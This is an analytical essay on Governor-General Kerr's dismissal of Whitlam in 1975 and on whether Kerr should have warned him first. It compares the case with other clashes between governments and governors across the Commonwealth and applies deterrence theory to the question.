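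The accounts therefore differ on whether it was a plan or a question, and Mason was recalling the conversation 37 years later. Kerr had replied to Yeend, a senior member of Whitlam's own department, that he could dismiss the prime minister without going through the palace. If Yeend passed that on (there is no evidence that he did), Whitlam had something close to a warning and took no action.

A critical reading of the Palace Letters in The Conversation goes further. According to the article, Whitlam told Kerr outright that he would replace him if Kerr obstructed the government's plan to hold a half-Senate election and, if the Senate still blocked the budget, an election for both houses in February 1976. The article describes the effect on Kerr as "moral hazard", meaning that the threat to his job tempted him into a reckless solution that suited himself. An open threat would be important evidence.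 But after the dismissal, when Kerr had every reason to cite one, he wrote instead about what he supposed Whitlam would do, and about remarks that Whitlam had made "sometimes jocularly, some times less so", as The Canberra Times quotes him, so it is safer not to rely on the article's claim of an open threat.

Paul Keating, a junior minister under Whitlam in 1975 and later prime minister, thought Whitlam should have gone directly to the Queen to have Kerr sacked. In The Nightly's *Gough Whitlam dismissal 50 years later*, Keating says he told Whitlam this after the dismissal. If Kerr resisted, Keating wanted the police to arrest him.

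Rodan reports, however, that several of those involved, including some of Whitlam's opponents, thought he was unlikely to rush to the palace to have Kerr removed. Twomey argues that Whitlam would have faced "a destructive political backlash" for trying to remove the umpire in the middle of the contest. Removing Kerr would not have got Whitlam his budget either, because the Senate would still have been refusing supply and the next governor-general would have faced the same problem.

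A recall could still have given Whitlam a more cooperative governor-general and prolonged the crisis until it was too late for an election before Christmas. Whitlam was combative and would have just learned that he would lose office the next day, so he may have thought this worth a backlash. On balance, there was a substantial chance that he would have asked for a recall, but a very small chance that he would have obtained one within a day. Kerr's case for silence depends on treating these two chances as the same.

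### The case for saying nothing

Kerr told both the palace and the British that his reason was to protect the Queen. *Letter James to Bevan*, a diplomatic letter of December 1975, records that Kerr had very much in mind the need to keep her out of the Australian political fight. Mason formed the same impression, although Kerr never discussed his reasons with him.

Rodan is not convinced. He argues that if Kerr had wanted to keep the palace out of the crisis, he could have minimized his contact with it. Instead, Kerr sent it a stream of letters about every development. Rodan also asks why the monarchy's reputation should have been Kerr's main concern in a dispute about who should govern Australia.

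Even if Kerr was sincere, he probably exaggerated the danger to the Queen from two rival dismissals. Suppose that Whitlam had sent her his advice to remove Kerr at two o'clock and Kerr had dismissed him at three. The Queen would have held a request from someone who was no longer prime minister, and Fraser, the new prime minister, would have advised her to ignore it. The episode would have been embarrassing and very public, but she could have waited, as she did years later when the prime minister and governor-general of Tuvalu tried to remove each other.

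Kerr's defenders add that Whitlam needed no warning, and that an explicit threat might have provoked him into seeking Kerr's recall. According to The Spectator Australia's *The Dismissal deniers* (2025), Whitlam joked in public about his own dismissal at least three times and "just didn't believe Kerr would have the courage to do it". *Come back, John Kerr* (2025), in the same magazine, treats Kerr's request for the government's legal opinion on Ellicott's statement as a tacit warning, from which Whitlam should have known that dismissal was "on the cards".

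These arguments are hard to reconcile. If Whitlam already knew everything a warning could have told him, a warning would not have provoked him to seek Kerr's recall, because he had known it for four weeks without doing so. A warning could have provoked him only by telling him something new. The Spectator Australia identifies what that was when it says that Whitlam did not believe Kerr would act, a mistake Kerr could have corrected in a sentence.

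If Kerr had corrected Whitlam's assumption that he would do nothing, Whitlam might have telephoned the palace to have him dismissed. He might equally have called an election, since he had refused one on that assumption. Kerr reported to the palace that Whitlam was immovable and that there was no point discussing alternatives with him. Rodan finds this strange in a former judge of the industrial court, who must have known from strikes that people abandon fixed positions when their circumstances change.

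The claim that Kerr tacitly warned Whitlam is weaker still. Kerr's request was indirect, and he gave an assurance that the crisis was not yet constitutional. A prime minister could reasonably have left reassured. Mason's statement also suggests how little Kerr thought he had to disclose. Whitlam had told Kerr not to consult Chief Justice Barwick, and Mason said that people would criticise Kerr for doing so without telling Whitlam. Kerr replied that Barwick's visit would appear in the vice-regal notes, the record of the governor-general's engagements, and that this was sufficient notice.

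### Did Kerr have a duty to warn?

Walter Bagehot, the usual authority, wrote in *The English Constitution* (1867) that the monarch had three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Rodan thinks Kerr made little use of the first and "clearly scored a Fail on the third".

Bagehot was describing rights, however, which a person may choose not to use. Ian Killey, an Australian writer on constitutional conventions, treats warning as a duty. Kirkpatrick reports his view that a vice-regal officer should never ambush a premier or prime minister, and should use the reserve powers only after adequate warning. Kirkpatrick adds that Kerr ignored the only Australian precedent, in which the governor of New South Wales warned Jack Lang before dismissing him in 1932.

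Kerr had a good reply to that in his memoirs, where he wrote that the governor had faced no risk of recall in 1932, whereas anyone considering the reserve powers generally had to take that risk into account. The same reply works against Bagehot, who was writing about Queen Victoria. She could warn her ministers as often as she liked because none of them could have her replaced, but the governor-general inherited the monarch's right to warn without that security.

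This makes a warning riskier for a governor-general than for a queen, but it does not show that Kerr was right to give none. Mason put the case for a warning to him most directly, though he was no ally of Whitlam's and accepted that Kerr had the power to dismiss him. Mason said that he first raised it in August. He told Kerr that, in fairness, the prime minister should first have the option of calling an election himself, and should know that Kerr would otherwise withdraw his commission. Mason pointed out that Whitlam would have a real advantage if he faced the voters as prime minister rather than just after the governor-general had dismissed him.

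Kerr and Mason spoke again in Sydney on Sunday 9 November, after Kerr had decided on the dismissal. Kerr arranged to meet at Lady Kerr's house because Whitlam was staying at Kirribilli House, next to the governor-general's Sydney residence, Admiralty House, and might have seen them together there. At dinner that evening Kerr said he would simply hand Whitlam a letter of dismissal. Mason told him he should first say that he had no alternative to dismissal unless Whitlam was willing to hold a general election. "I know that," said Kerr. Mason warned that people would otherwise accuse him of deception, and advised him to work out what to do if Whitlam asked for time. Kerr made no comment and asked Mason to draft the letter.

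All this comes from Mason, and Hocking (2026) does not believe him. In *Anthony Mason's legacy*, written the week Mason died, she points out that Kerr's 14-page account of their conversations does not mention any advice to warn Whitlam. She also doubts Mason because he drafted a dismissal letter when he knew that Kerr had given no warning.

Kerr's failure to mention any advice to warn Whitlam proves little. He wrote his account to show that a distinguished judge had supported him, so he had good reason to leave out advice he had ignored. Mason's draft of the dismissal letter is also weak evidence against Mason's story. Kerr would have needed a letter ready even if he gave Whitlam a last chance, because by Mason's account the warning was to come at the same meeting. Mason had a reputation to protect, and he said nothing until Kerr's papers had exposed his role. But his story is coherent, and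 he did not use it to disown Kerr, concluding that Kerr had "acted consistently with his duty" except in failing to warn the prime minister.

Sir Paul Hasluck, Kerr's predecessor, thought the failure began much earlier. Hasluck had been a senior minister on the Liberal side of politics, so party loyalty cannot explain his criticism. In conversations recorded in 1985 and 1986 with Clyde Cameron, a former minister of Whitlam's, he said the issue was less constitutional power than whether Kerr and Whitlam had talked to each other as convention required. In Kerr's place, he said, he would have raised matters with Whitlam "at a much earlier stage". He was not sure he would have seen Fraser at all. If he had, he would have ended the meeting once Fraser threatened to criticise him publicly.

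Hasluck also claimed that Australian political history would have been quite different if he had stayed in office for two more years. This claim is impossible to test and rather flattering to him. But Sir William Heseltine, Charteris's colleague and later successor, agreed with it, and said the palace's "view" was that Kerr should have waited several more days. Twomey reports that Charteris told Hasluck in 1977 that there would never have been a crisis if Kerr had won Whitlam's confidence and respect earlier.

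The useful part of Hasluck's criticism is about timing. In Port Moresby in September, Kerr could have told Whitlam that he regarded dismissal as a real possibility, without demanding anything. Whitlam would have had no immediate reason to seek Kerr's recall, and he would have planned the next two months differently. Kerr kept his options open instead, and by the time he chose one in November, a warning had to be an ultimatum with a deadline, which made it dangerous.

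According to Kirkpatrick, Killey argues that a warning could have led to three outcomes. Whitlam might have changed his advice and called an election, Whitlam might have had Kerr recalled, or Kerr might have dismissed Whitlam after giving him the chance to change course. Killey considers any of these better than what happened, because each would have respected that Whitlam had the confidence of the House.

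People who think that the House alone decides who governs will find this persuasive. Kerr, however, held that a government needed supply from both houses. On that view, a recall would have let a prime minister who could not get supply escape the only official able to remove him. But even by Kerr's principles, an election called by Whitlam or a dismissal after a warning would have been better than a dismissal without one. Of the three possible results of a warning, only the recall would have been worse, and it was the least likely to happen in time.

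### What the fiftieth anniversary added

Around the fiftieth anniversary of Whitlam's dismissal, in November 2025, the current Governor-General, Sam Mostyn, said of Kerr's failure to warn Whitlam, "I would not act in that way". Hocking's *A calculated plot, an ambush, a coup*, published in Pearls and Irritations, quotes her as saying that the job is to use "the powers of encouragement and warning" with the prime minister and cabinet. She also said that she would not look to the King for guidance on such matters.

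Conventions depend on what office-holders accept as binding, so Mostyn's public promise of a warning is some evidence of what the convention now requires, though such a promise is easy to make when nobody is blocking supply. A prime minister she dismissed without warning could quote it back at her. Mostyn has not renounced the power to dismiss. Region (2025) quotes her as saying that the reserve powers exist "in the interest of stability" and that she would not say a dismissal could never happen again, though she plainly did not expect one.

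Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the dismissal a "calculated plot" and a "partisan political ambush". In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Radio interview*, he was asked whether it could happen again and answered, "No, I don't think so". Hocking regards Albanese's words as a pivotal change in how Australians understand 1975. But AAP's *Howard recalls Whitlam's terrible mistake 50 years on* reports that John Howard, a former Liberal prime minister, said critics had treated Kerr unfairly and that "fate cast him in a very difficult position".

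In the anniversary year, Davidson revived an old proposal for a code of practice, in which parliament would set out the principles it expects a governor-general to follow. The Australian Constitutional Convention had listed 18 conventions in 1985, but the list had no formal authority. Parliament could use a code to make clear whether a governor-general must warn the prime minister, but the code would not stop a prime minister who had been warned from seeking the governor-general's recall.

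Jules Léger, the Canadian governor-general in 1975, met Kerr twice after the dismissal and kept notes, which Hocking found in the Canadian archives. Pearls and Irritations' *Whitlam dismissal secrets unearthed from the archives of the Canadian governor-general* describes the notes. In London in 1977, Kerr spent most of an hour defending himself. In Ottawa in 1979, he was "less sure" and "asking himself questions", but he told Léger that the Queen and Charteris had approved of his position.

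Hocking calls this the first indication from Kerr himself that the Queen approved. But it is only Léger's note of what Kerr said, and Kerr badly wanted royal approval. It also concerns what the Queen thought after the dismissal, so it does not show that she knew beforehand or that she would have refused to recall Kerr if Whitlam had asked. Charteris's praise in his letter of 17 November has the same limit. He commended Kerr for not telling the Queen what he was about to do, which is different from not telling Whitlam.

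In another note, Léger recorded the Queen telling him in 1977 that the palace "had intervened" to persuade Kerr to resign, after Kerr had embarrassed himself in public more than once. Whitlam was long out of power by then. A year and a half earlier, just after the dismissal, the palace had begged Kerr not to resign because people would take it as an admission of error. Léger was not surprised that it later wanted him gone. He wrote that a governor-general can intervene in politics only once and must then leave, like a bee that dies after it stings.

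### Two letters on the desk

In the same letter of 17 November 1975, Charteris wrote that nobody had been able to tell him what Kerr should have done instead, and that Kerr's critics were obliged to. Mason had already given Kerr an answer over dinner, and Rodan has since developed it into a specific plan. When Whitlam arrived on 11 November, Kerr could have told him that there were two letters in the room, one dismissing him and another advising a general election, which needed only Whitlam's signature. If Whitlam signed, Kerr would not need the dismissal letter.

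If Whitlam had refused, Kerr could have handed him the dismissal on the spot. The afternoon would then have gone as it did, with Fraser waiting down the corridor, except that Whitlam would have turned down an explicit choice. Kerr's supporters could have relied heavily on that refusal to defend him in the years that followed.

If Whitlam had asked for time, Kerr would have needed the reply that Mason had advised him to prepare. He could have offered ten minutes, or none. Nobody could have arranged a recall from Kerr's study in ten minutes, when it was two in the morning in London. A full day would have brought back the risk of recall and used up nearly all the time left. By Mason's recollection, Kerr believed that the instructions for a December election had to go out by the Wednesday, presumably 12 November. Kerr would have had time to give longer notice if he had spoken on the Sunday, when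 he had already made up his mind and Whitlam was next door.

Whitlam might also have signed advice for an election. Fraser would then have had the election he had been demanding and no obvious reason to keep refusing supply, although Kerr would have been wise to get Fraser's assurance first. Whitlam would have fought the campaign as prime minister. He would have complained, with justice, that Kerr had forced the election on him by threatening dismissal. But the voters would have settled the dispute without Kerr first putting the opposition in office.

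Rodan thinks this plan would have ruled out a race to the palace, but it would have done so only until Whitlam left the room. After signing, Whitlam would still have been prime minister and could have asked for Kerr's recall that afternoon. With several weeks of campaigning ahead, he might even have got it. Kerr could have protected the election by dissolving parliament as soon as he had Whitlam's signature, but he would still have risked being recalled. If Kerr was as indifferent to his position as he told the palace, this risk should not have stopped him.

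## What happened in other clashes between governments and governors?

Other clashes between governments and vice-regal officers help test whether Kerr was right to fear recall, and right to claim that Sir Philip Game, the governor of New South Wales, ran no such risk when he warned Premier Jack Lang in 1932. The relevant facts in each are who acted first, who had to approve the governor's removal, how long the removal took, and who was still in office afterwards.

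### Lang and Game

Kerr had known the story since he was at school. *The Game-Lang Crisis* (1978), a chapter of his memoirs, begins with Lang's election victory in October 1930, when Kerr was sixteen. Lang led a Labor government with a big majority in the lower house but a minority in the upper house, the Legislative Council, whose members the governor appointed on the government's advice. Lang wanted enough new Labor members to pass his bills and eventually abolish the Council. On 23 March 1931 the governor, Game, refused to appoint them.

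Game also told Lang that perhaps, as governor, he ought to dismiss the ministry. He soon changed his mind, and wrote to Lang on 26 March that it would be quite wrong to ask for Lang's resignation, because people would say that the king's representative was taking sides. But Lang had now heard from the governor himself that dismissal was possible, nearly fourteen months before it happened.

Right after the refusal, people close to the ministry told reporters that Lang would immediately ask the British government to recall Game, according to the Auckland Star's *LANG BALKED* (1931). Two days later, Lang told his Crown Law Department to draft the documents. The Auckland Star's *N.S.W. GOVERNOR* (1931) added that ministers would consult Labor's members of parliament before deciding whether to send them. *The Times* thought that nothing could be more improper than advising the king to recall a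 governor because he and his ministers disagreed about his duty.

It is less clear that Lang ever sent the request. The Spectator (1931) stated in London on 28 March that he had, but he had ordered the drafts only three days earlier. In June the Waikato Times' *N.S.W. STATE GOVERNOR* (1931) reported from Sydney that the British government had heard the case "presumably presented" by Lang's representative in London, A. C. Willis, and would not consider a recall. The Hokitika Guardian's *N.S.W. POLITICS* (1931) records that Willis told the press in July he had no instructions to ask for Game's recall. Willis thought Game had acted sincerely but misread the feeling of the people, and he hoped for a compromise.

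J. H. Thomas, the British minister responsible, told the Commons on 29 July only that Willis had made "certain representations" and that he was still considering them (Hansard, 1931). Four days later, a London newspaper claimed that Lang had demanded the recall and that Thomas had declined. *DISPUTE WITH GOVERNOR* (Taranaki Daily News, 1931) reported both this claim and Lang's denial.

Willis probably complained about Game and left the possibility of a recall implicit. That would explain both Thomas's vague answer and Lang's denial. Lang certainly prepared to seek Game's removal and let people know it, but there is no good evidence that he formally requested it.

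Game partly gave in to Lang in November 1931 by appointing 25 Labor members to the Council. By May 1932 they were quarrelling about money. Lang was resisting payment of interest to British bondholders, and the federal parliament had passed laws to seize the state's revenue and use it to pay the bondholders. The High Court upheld those laws twice in April. Lang responded by directing state officers to stop paying money into the banks where the federal government could take it.

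Game considered this illegal. He told Lang that unless it stopped, he would find ministers able to "carry on essential services without breaking the law" (quoted in Kirkpatrick). Lang would neither withdraw the instruction nor resign, and Game dismissed him on 13 May. The final exchange took about a day, long enough for Lang to cable London, but British ministers had little reason to rescue a premier who was refusing to pay British bondholders.

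Their attitude was plain enough afterwards. James Maxton, a socialist MP from Glasgow, put down a motion in the Commons asking the king to recall Game. Hansard's *Governor of New South Wales* has Stanley Baldwin, answering for the government, refusing him time for a debate and calling the dismissal "perfectly constitutional". According to the Auckland Star's *DEMAND FOR RECALL* (1932), Baldwin also said that he understood London had no jurisdiction, and that the coming state election would decide the question. (He promised to look into the jurisdiction point, as well he might, since state governors were still London's business.)

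The election was a greater danger to Game than the dismissal had been. The Auckland Star's *LANG'S AIM* (1932) reported talk in Sydney that Lang, if he won, would insist on Game's immediate recall and wanted to replace him with A. B. Piddington, a judge who had resigned in protest at the dismissal. About 200,000 Labor supporters paraded in Sydney on election eve, TIME reported, but the party lost 31 seats and kept only 24. Game remained governor until 1935, according to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Sir Philip Woolcott Game*.

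Kerr was therefore close to right. Lang could not have had Game recalled unless British ministers agreed, and they showed no sign of wanting to help. "No risk" is a slight overstatement, because Game could not have been certain in March 1931 that London would support him. Kerr could also have cited the episode as some support for his own case, since Lang's side started talking about recall as soon as Game refused it something, which is how Kerr expected Whitlam to behave.

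### Telavi and Italeli

The closest case to the race that Kerr feared occurred in Tuvalu, a Pacific country of fewer than 11,000 people that kept the Queen as head of state when it became independent in 1978. In August 2013 Prime Minister Willy Telavi tried to have Governor-General Sir Iakoba Italeli removed, and Italeli dismissed Telavi.

The dispute started when the finance minister, Lotoala Metia, died on 21 December 2012, leaving the opposition with seven of the remaining fourteen seats in parliament. Telavi, who was also the minister responsible for elections, did not call a by-election. He argued that threats and intimidation on Metia's island, Nukufetau, would prevent a fair vote. The island's leaders replied that Nukufetau was peaceful, and pointed out that Telavi had held a by-election after a month when a seat on another island fell vacant the year before.

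The opposition went to court, and on 24 May the High Court of Tuvalu (2013) ruled that the minister had to issue a notice of election as soon as a seat fell vacant and could not delay it. An opposition candidate won the by-election on 28 June with 67 per cent of the vote, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Tuvalu (1978-present)*, a chronology of the country's political conflicts. The opposition now had eight of the fifteen seats.

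Telavi then tried to protect his position by keeping parliament closed. It had to meet only once a year, so in theory he could have waited until December. According to Pacific Media Watch's *TUVALU* (2013), he told Radio Australia that parliament did not need to sit unless there was "something to discuss". On 3 July Italeli overrode him and ordered parliament to meet at the end of the month.

On 30 July, members rejected Telavi's motion to dissolve parliament by eight votes to five. The health minister, Taom Tanukale, resigned his seat the same day, so the government lost a vote but gained another vacancy. The next day the Speaker adjourned parliament for six weeks to allow for a by-election. The Speaker also ruled out any vote of confidence while a constituency had no member, according to Twomey's lecture at the Australian Parliament, *Parliament, the Executive and ViceRegal Reserve Powers*.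 By then the opposition had spent a month trying to use its clear majority.

Accounts differ on who acted first on 1 August. In Twomey's version, Telavi advised the Queen to dismiss Italeli, and Italeli then dismissed Telavi. The Arkansas chronology gives the same order and puts both events on the same day. AFP reported that Italeli first ordered Telavi's removal, and that Telavi then wrote to the Queen to inform her that he was dismissing Italeli.

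Part of the difficulty is that Telavi both made a public announcement and wrote to the Queen. RNZ's *Tensions rise in Tuvalu as parliament meets against PM's wishes* (2013) cites an opposition member, Taukelina Finikaso, who said that Telavi had announced before the proclamation that he would remove Italeli. Telavi said he tried to see Italeli, concluded from a message from security that Italeli had no time for him, and went back to his cabinet, which decided to remove Italeli for no longer cooperating with the government. Pacific Media Watch places the letter after the announcement and describes the announcement as Telavi's reaction to the calling of parliament, which could mean either the July summons or Italeli's order to sit again on 2 August.

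Most likely, Telavi announced Italeli's removal first and Italeli dismissed him within hours. The letter to the Queen may have gone before or after the dismissal. If it went after, it would not have counted as advice to her, and AFP was right about the letter while the other accounts were right about the announcement.

The Queen didn't reply to Prime Minister Telavi's letter dismissing Italeli as Tuvalu's governor-general. A senior source in Italeli's office told AFP that Italeli remained in office until she confirmed his removal. Italeli had meanwhile appointed the opposition leader, Enele Sopoaga, as caretaker, and his staff had written to every member of parliament and to the police commissioner. Sopoaga said his job was specifically to see the vote of no confidence through, according to RNZ's *Motion of no confidence debate underway in Tuvalu* (2013). On 2 August parliament spent the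 morning debating whether Italeli's proclamation was legal, then voted the Telavi government out by eight to four, with one abstention. Within days parliament elected Sopoaga prime minister.

Twomey concludes that in such a race "the governor-general always wins", because the palace delays acting on the prime minister's advice and then discards it once the prime minister has lost office. Italeli's case adds evidence that the 1975 case cannot provide, because by most accounts he acted knowing that the prime minister was trying to have him removed. The attempt did not stop him and may have led him to act sooner.

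Tuvalu's governor-general had advantages that Kerr lacked. A majority of parliament already wanted Telavi gone, and a court had already ruled that Telavi could not delay the by-election. Sopoaga needed to last only a day before members could confirm the change, whereas Fraser lost a vote in the House on his first afternoon. The Tuvalu case is good evidence that a governor-general can dismiss a prime minister before the prime minister can have him removed, but much weaker evidence that he can do so when the lower house opposes him.

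Telavi did not accept the result. A week later he still maintained that Italeli had no right to dismiss him, and the chief justice was considering the question, according to RNZ's *Tuvalu's former prime minister stands by recent actions* (2013). The Pacific Institute of Public Policy's *Controversy persists in Tuvalu* reported that the courts might still have to settle the new government's position.

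### Other governors who moved first

In Pakistan, the governor-general acted first, against a prime minister who had a majority. In April 1953 Ghulam Muhammad dismissed Khawaja Nazimuddin, whose government had just got its budget through the assembly. Nazimuddin then tried to have the Queen remove Ghulam Muhammad, which Twomey lists as a "failed attempt". By that time he had already lost the office that entitled him to advise her.

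In September 1954 Pakistan's assembly passed a law obliging the governor-general, Ghulam Muhammad, to act on ministers' advice. He dissolved the assembly the following month and stayed in office until 1955. The prime minister's power of recall failed in Pakistan because it was slow, although its defenders describe it as the remedy for this kind of governor-general. A procedure that favours whoever acts first will protect a governor-general who is abusing his powers as readily as one who is defending the constitution.

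Sir Adesoji Aderemi, governor of the Western Region of Nigeria, also acted first and still lost his post. In May 1962 a majority of the regional assembly signed a letter withdrawing support from the premier, Samuel Akintola, and Aderemi dismissed him. Akintola insisted that only a vote in the assembly could show he had lost its confidence. Members then fought in the chamber, and the federal government declared an emergency and appointed an administrator. Aderemi had left office by the time Akintola returned as premier at the start of 1963.

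In May 1963 the Privy Council in London, Nigeria's highest court of appeal, decided that Aderemi had dismissed Akintola lawfully. The region's legislature then changed its constitution retrospectively to override the ruling. Aderemi's own removal was clearly part of a fight over a check on the government, but it came months after he had used his power. The federal government, which took charge of the region and later let Akintola return to office, did more to bring about that removal than the premier's right to complain to the Queen.

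Canada has older examples of removal as punishment. Arthur Berriedale Keith's *Responsible government in the Dominions* describes how Luc Letellier, the lieutenant-governor of Quebec, dismissed a ministry in 1878 although it had a majority in the lower house. Canada's federal government controls the removal of lieutenant-governors. Letellier was a Liberal, and after Sir John Macdonald's Conservatives won the next federal election, both federal houses voted along party lines to censure him, and he lost his post. Keith dates the recall to 1878, but it came in July 1879, about sixteen months after the dismissal, once the governor-general had asked London whether he had to follow his ministers' advice.

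These cases suggest that Kerr was worried about the less common danger, removal before he could act. Aderemi and Letellier both acted first and lost their posts later, because the politicians with power over their offices were on the other side of the dispute. Secrecy doesn't protect a governor from being removed afterwards, since the government finds out about its own dismissal anyway.

Force can end a clash faster than either procedure. In March 1967 Sierra Leone's governor-general, Sir Henry Lightfoot Boston, appointed the opposition leader, Siaka Stevens, as prime minister after an election. The head of the army promptly arrested both men. Italeli's decision to write to the police commissioner looks sensible in light of this, since a proclamation is only useful if the police and army respect it.

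St Kitts comes closest to being a case where a recall stopped a governor who was still resisting. Sir Probyn Inniss was governor of St Kitts-Nevis, which governed itself but remained linked to Britain. In 1980 he recognised a coalition under Kennedy Simmonds as the new government, although Labour had won more votes. A year later he and the government fell out over a law. According to Historic St. Kitts, they disagreed about whether its title should include Anguilla, an island that had broken away from the state.

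A British minister told the Commons that Inniss had lost his post on 26 November 1981, at the premier's request. The reasons, according to Hansard (1981), were that their working relationship had "broken down irretrievably" and that official business was being obstructed. If Inniss was holding up a law that he thought improper, he was checking the government in a small way, and it responded by having him removed. The minister described a breakdown between colleagues, but that would also be a convenient way to describe removing a governor who had said no. He did not say when the premier made the request, so we don't know how quickly Inniss was removed. But Inniss was not trying to dismiss anyone, and there is no sign that he and the premier were racing to act first.

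### Removals with other causes

James McNeill, the governor-general of the Irish Free State, lost office in 1932 without having tried to restrain the government. Éamon de Valera became head of government that March and wanted to diminish the office, which he regarded as a relic of British rule. Two of his ministers walked out of a reception when McNeill arrived, and there were other snubs during the summer. McNeill demanded an apology and, when he did not get a satisfactory one, published the correspondence against the government's wishes. De Valera advised George V to remove him. The king instead arranged for McNeill to resign, and McNeill had left office by early November.

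McNeill's case confirmed in practice that Dominion ministers could advise a governor-general's removal as well as his appointment, which Lord Macmillan had only presumed two years earlier. The removal took a few months. McNeill had no reason to dismiss anyone during those months, but a governor-general who did would have had ample time to act.

St Lucia changed its governor-general in 1982 for party-political reasons. Boswell Williams had become acting governor-general in June 1980, under a Labour government, after Sir Allen Lewis resigned. John Compton, Labour's main opponent, won the election of May 1982 (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1982). Williams left office on 13 December, and Lewis returned to the post.

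The Government of Saint Lucia's *Former Governor General, Boswell Williams, passes* (2014) calls Williams's departure a resignation, while Twomey lists it as a removal. Both may be fair, since a governor-general who knows he is about to be recalled will usually prefer to resign. The government notice also mentions that Williams presided over the rejection of Prime Minister Allan Louisy's budget, but Louisy had left office the year before the election and was not the one who wanted Williams removed. George V had feared this kind of change in 1930, and St Lucia went through it twice in three years.

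Papua New Guinea's 1991 dispute is the strongest argument for the power of recall. A tribunal found the deputy prime minister, Ted Diro, guilty of misconduct in office and recommended his dismissal. The governor-general, Sir Serei Eri, who had belonged to Diro's party, had a duty to dismiss him but refused. Prime Minister Rabbie Namaliu's government asked the Queen to remove Eri, who resigned within days, before she had to act.

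Eri was using his office to protect a minister from the law, and the threat of removal worked quickly because he had no plausible defence and had not tried to dismiss the prime minister. The case fits Peter Howell's argument that the governor-general and the prime minister check each other. Eri gave up, and Twomey's "masterly inactivity" gains time only for a governor-general who is prepared to stay.

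### Clashes without a recall

A government can often do as well against a governor by resigning as by having the governor recalled. In 1911 the Labor government of New South Wales lost its majority when two of its members gave up their seats. William Holman, who was leading the government, asked the lieutenant-governor, Sir William Cullen, to suspend parliament until the by-elections. Cullen refused, and the government resigned. According to Twomey, Holman had calculated correctly that the opposition leader could not govern and would not get an election. Cullen had to take Labor back and grant the request he had refused.

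Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, used the same tactic in 1926, with more luck. The governor-general, Lord Byng, refused him an election, so King resigned, and Byng appointed the Conservative Arthur Meighen. Meighen's government soon lost a confidence motion by one vote, cast by a member who said he had dozed off and forgotten his agreement not to vote. Byng then granted Meighen an election, which King won. Byng's term was nearly over, so there was no need to recall him.

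The clash most relevant to Kerr's argument took place in Queensland in November 1987, when the premier, Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, had lost his party's support. The governor, Sir Walter Campbell, warned him that if he resigned in the hope of forming a new ministry, Campbell might not reappoint him. The premier could seek Campbell's recall under the Australia Acts, so Campbell was as vulnerable to dismissal as Kerr had been. He gave the warning anyway and kept his post, and Bjelke-Petersen was out of office within weeks.

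Campbell's case shows that a removable governor can sometimes warn a premier and keep his office, but his warning was milder than the one Kerr would have had to give. Campbell was not prepared to dismiss Bjelke-Petersen without a vote in parliament, and Bjelke-Petersen, whose own party had deserted him, was in a weak position to demand anything from the palace.

### What the record leaves out

No prime minister or premier in these cases completed a recall in time to prevent his own dismissal. This is evidence against Kerr's fear, but it is weaker than it seems because most of the cases involve governors who acted. A governor who considers dismissing a prime minister but drops the idea out of concern for his own position will issue no proclamation and probably write no letter. Twomey's rule that the governor-general always wins therefore applies only to those willing to attempt a dismissal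 before they can be recalled.

Game's motive is hard to determine, even though his case is well documented. He withdrew his suggestion of dismissal on 26 March 1931, the day after Lang ordered the recall papers. His letter gave a different reason, the risk of seeming to take sides, and he may have meant it. But if he had been worried about his job, he would have been very unlikely to tell Lang. Historians know about Kerr's fear of removal mainly because he repeatedly mentioned it to the palace and the letters survived.

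Nobody can tell from a list of public clashes how often the threat of recall has kept a governor quiet. It is just as hard to identify prime ministers who behaved better because a governor might dismiss them, or governors who were appointed because they seemed unlikely to cause trouble. The table therefore compares only public clashes.

| Clash | Who moved first | Who had to approve the governor's removal | How long removal took | Who remained in office |
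|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1878–79 | Letellier, by dismissing the ministry | Governor-general of Canada, on federal ministers' advice | About 16 months after the dismissal | Neither Letellier nor the premier he dismissed |
| New South Wales, 1931–32 | Lang prepared a recall request in 1931; Game dismissed him in 1932 | The king, on British ministers' advice | No removal | Game |
| Irish Free State, 1932 | De Valera's government | The king, on de Valera's advice | A few months; McNeill resigned | De Valera |
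| Pakistan, 1953 | Ghulam Muhammad, by dismissing Nazimuddin | The Queen | No removal | Ghulam Muhammad |
| Western Region of Nigeria, 1962 | Aderemi, by dismissing Akintola | The Queen | About seven months after the dismissal | Akintola, after an emergency |
| St Kitts, 1981 | Unclear; the two sides fell out over a law | The Queen, after the premier's request to London | Unknown | Simmonds |
| St Lucia, 1981–82 | Compton's new government | The Queen, on the prime minister's advice | About seven months after the election | Compton |
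| Papua New Guinea, 1991 | Eri, by refusing to dismiss Diro | The Queen, on the government's advice | Days; Eri resigned | Namaliu |
| Tuvalu, 2013 | Probably Telavi, but accounts differ | The Queen, on the prime minister's advice | No removal | Italeli |

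## Can a warning be credible if the person giving it can be removed first?

A governor-general who acts quickly can usually survive a clash, as Italeli did in Tuvalu. Preventing the clash with a warning is harder, because the warning gives the prime minister time to seek the governor-general's recall. The warning can still be credible, depending mostly on how long the recall would take and whether the prime minister believes the governor-general will carry out the threat.

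### Acting and deterring

The problem is the same for any guardian, meaning anyone who holds an emergency power to check another party. A guardian can use the power in a crisis, and can also deter misconduct by making the other party expect the guardian to use the power in response.

Writing about nuclear strategy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that fighting a war and exploiting the threat of one take different skills, and that armed forces are trained mainly for fighting. He also pointed out that a successful strike by employees may be one that never takes place.

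Deterrence requires more of the guardian than action does, because the government must know which actions to avoid and believe that the guardian would respond, even if responding did some harm. As Schelling noted, a threat also implies a promise that the other side will be safe if it complies. A guardian who plans in secret cannot meet these conditions. Kerr, for example, made no demand of Whitlam, so Whitlam had no chance to comply.

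An official whom the government can remove can deter it only if it thinks the official is likely to dismiss it, but a government that thinks so may remove the official first. Kerr kept Whitlam thinking that dismissal was unlikely. This preserved Kerr's ability to dismiss him, but Kerr gave up any influence that an open threat might have had in the weeks before.

New Zealand resolved a crisis in 1984 without a dismissal. Prime Minister Robert Muldoon, who had lost an election but was still in office, refused the incoming government's instruction to devalue the dollar. Kirkpatrick recounts that Muldoon's deputy, Jim McLay, planned to force the issue in cabinet and, if that failed, to ask the governor-general to dismiss him. The governor-general, Sir David Beattie, promised to do so if he was assured that Muldoon had lost the support of his cabinet and his party's members of parliament. Muldoon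 gave way after his senior colleagues confronted him. It is unclear whether he knew about Beattie's promise, so the colleagues deserve most of the credit, but they could press him harder because they had a way to replace him.

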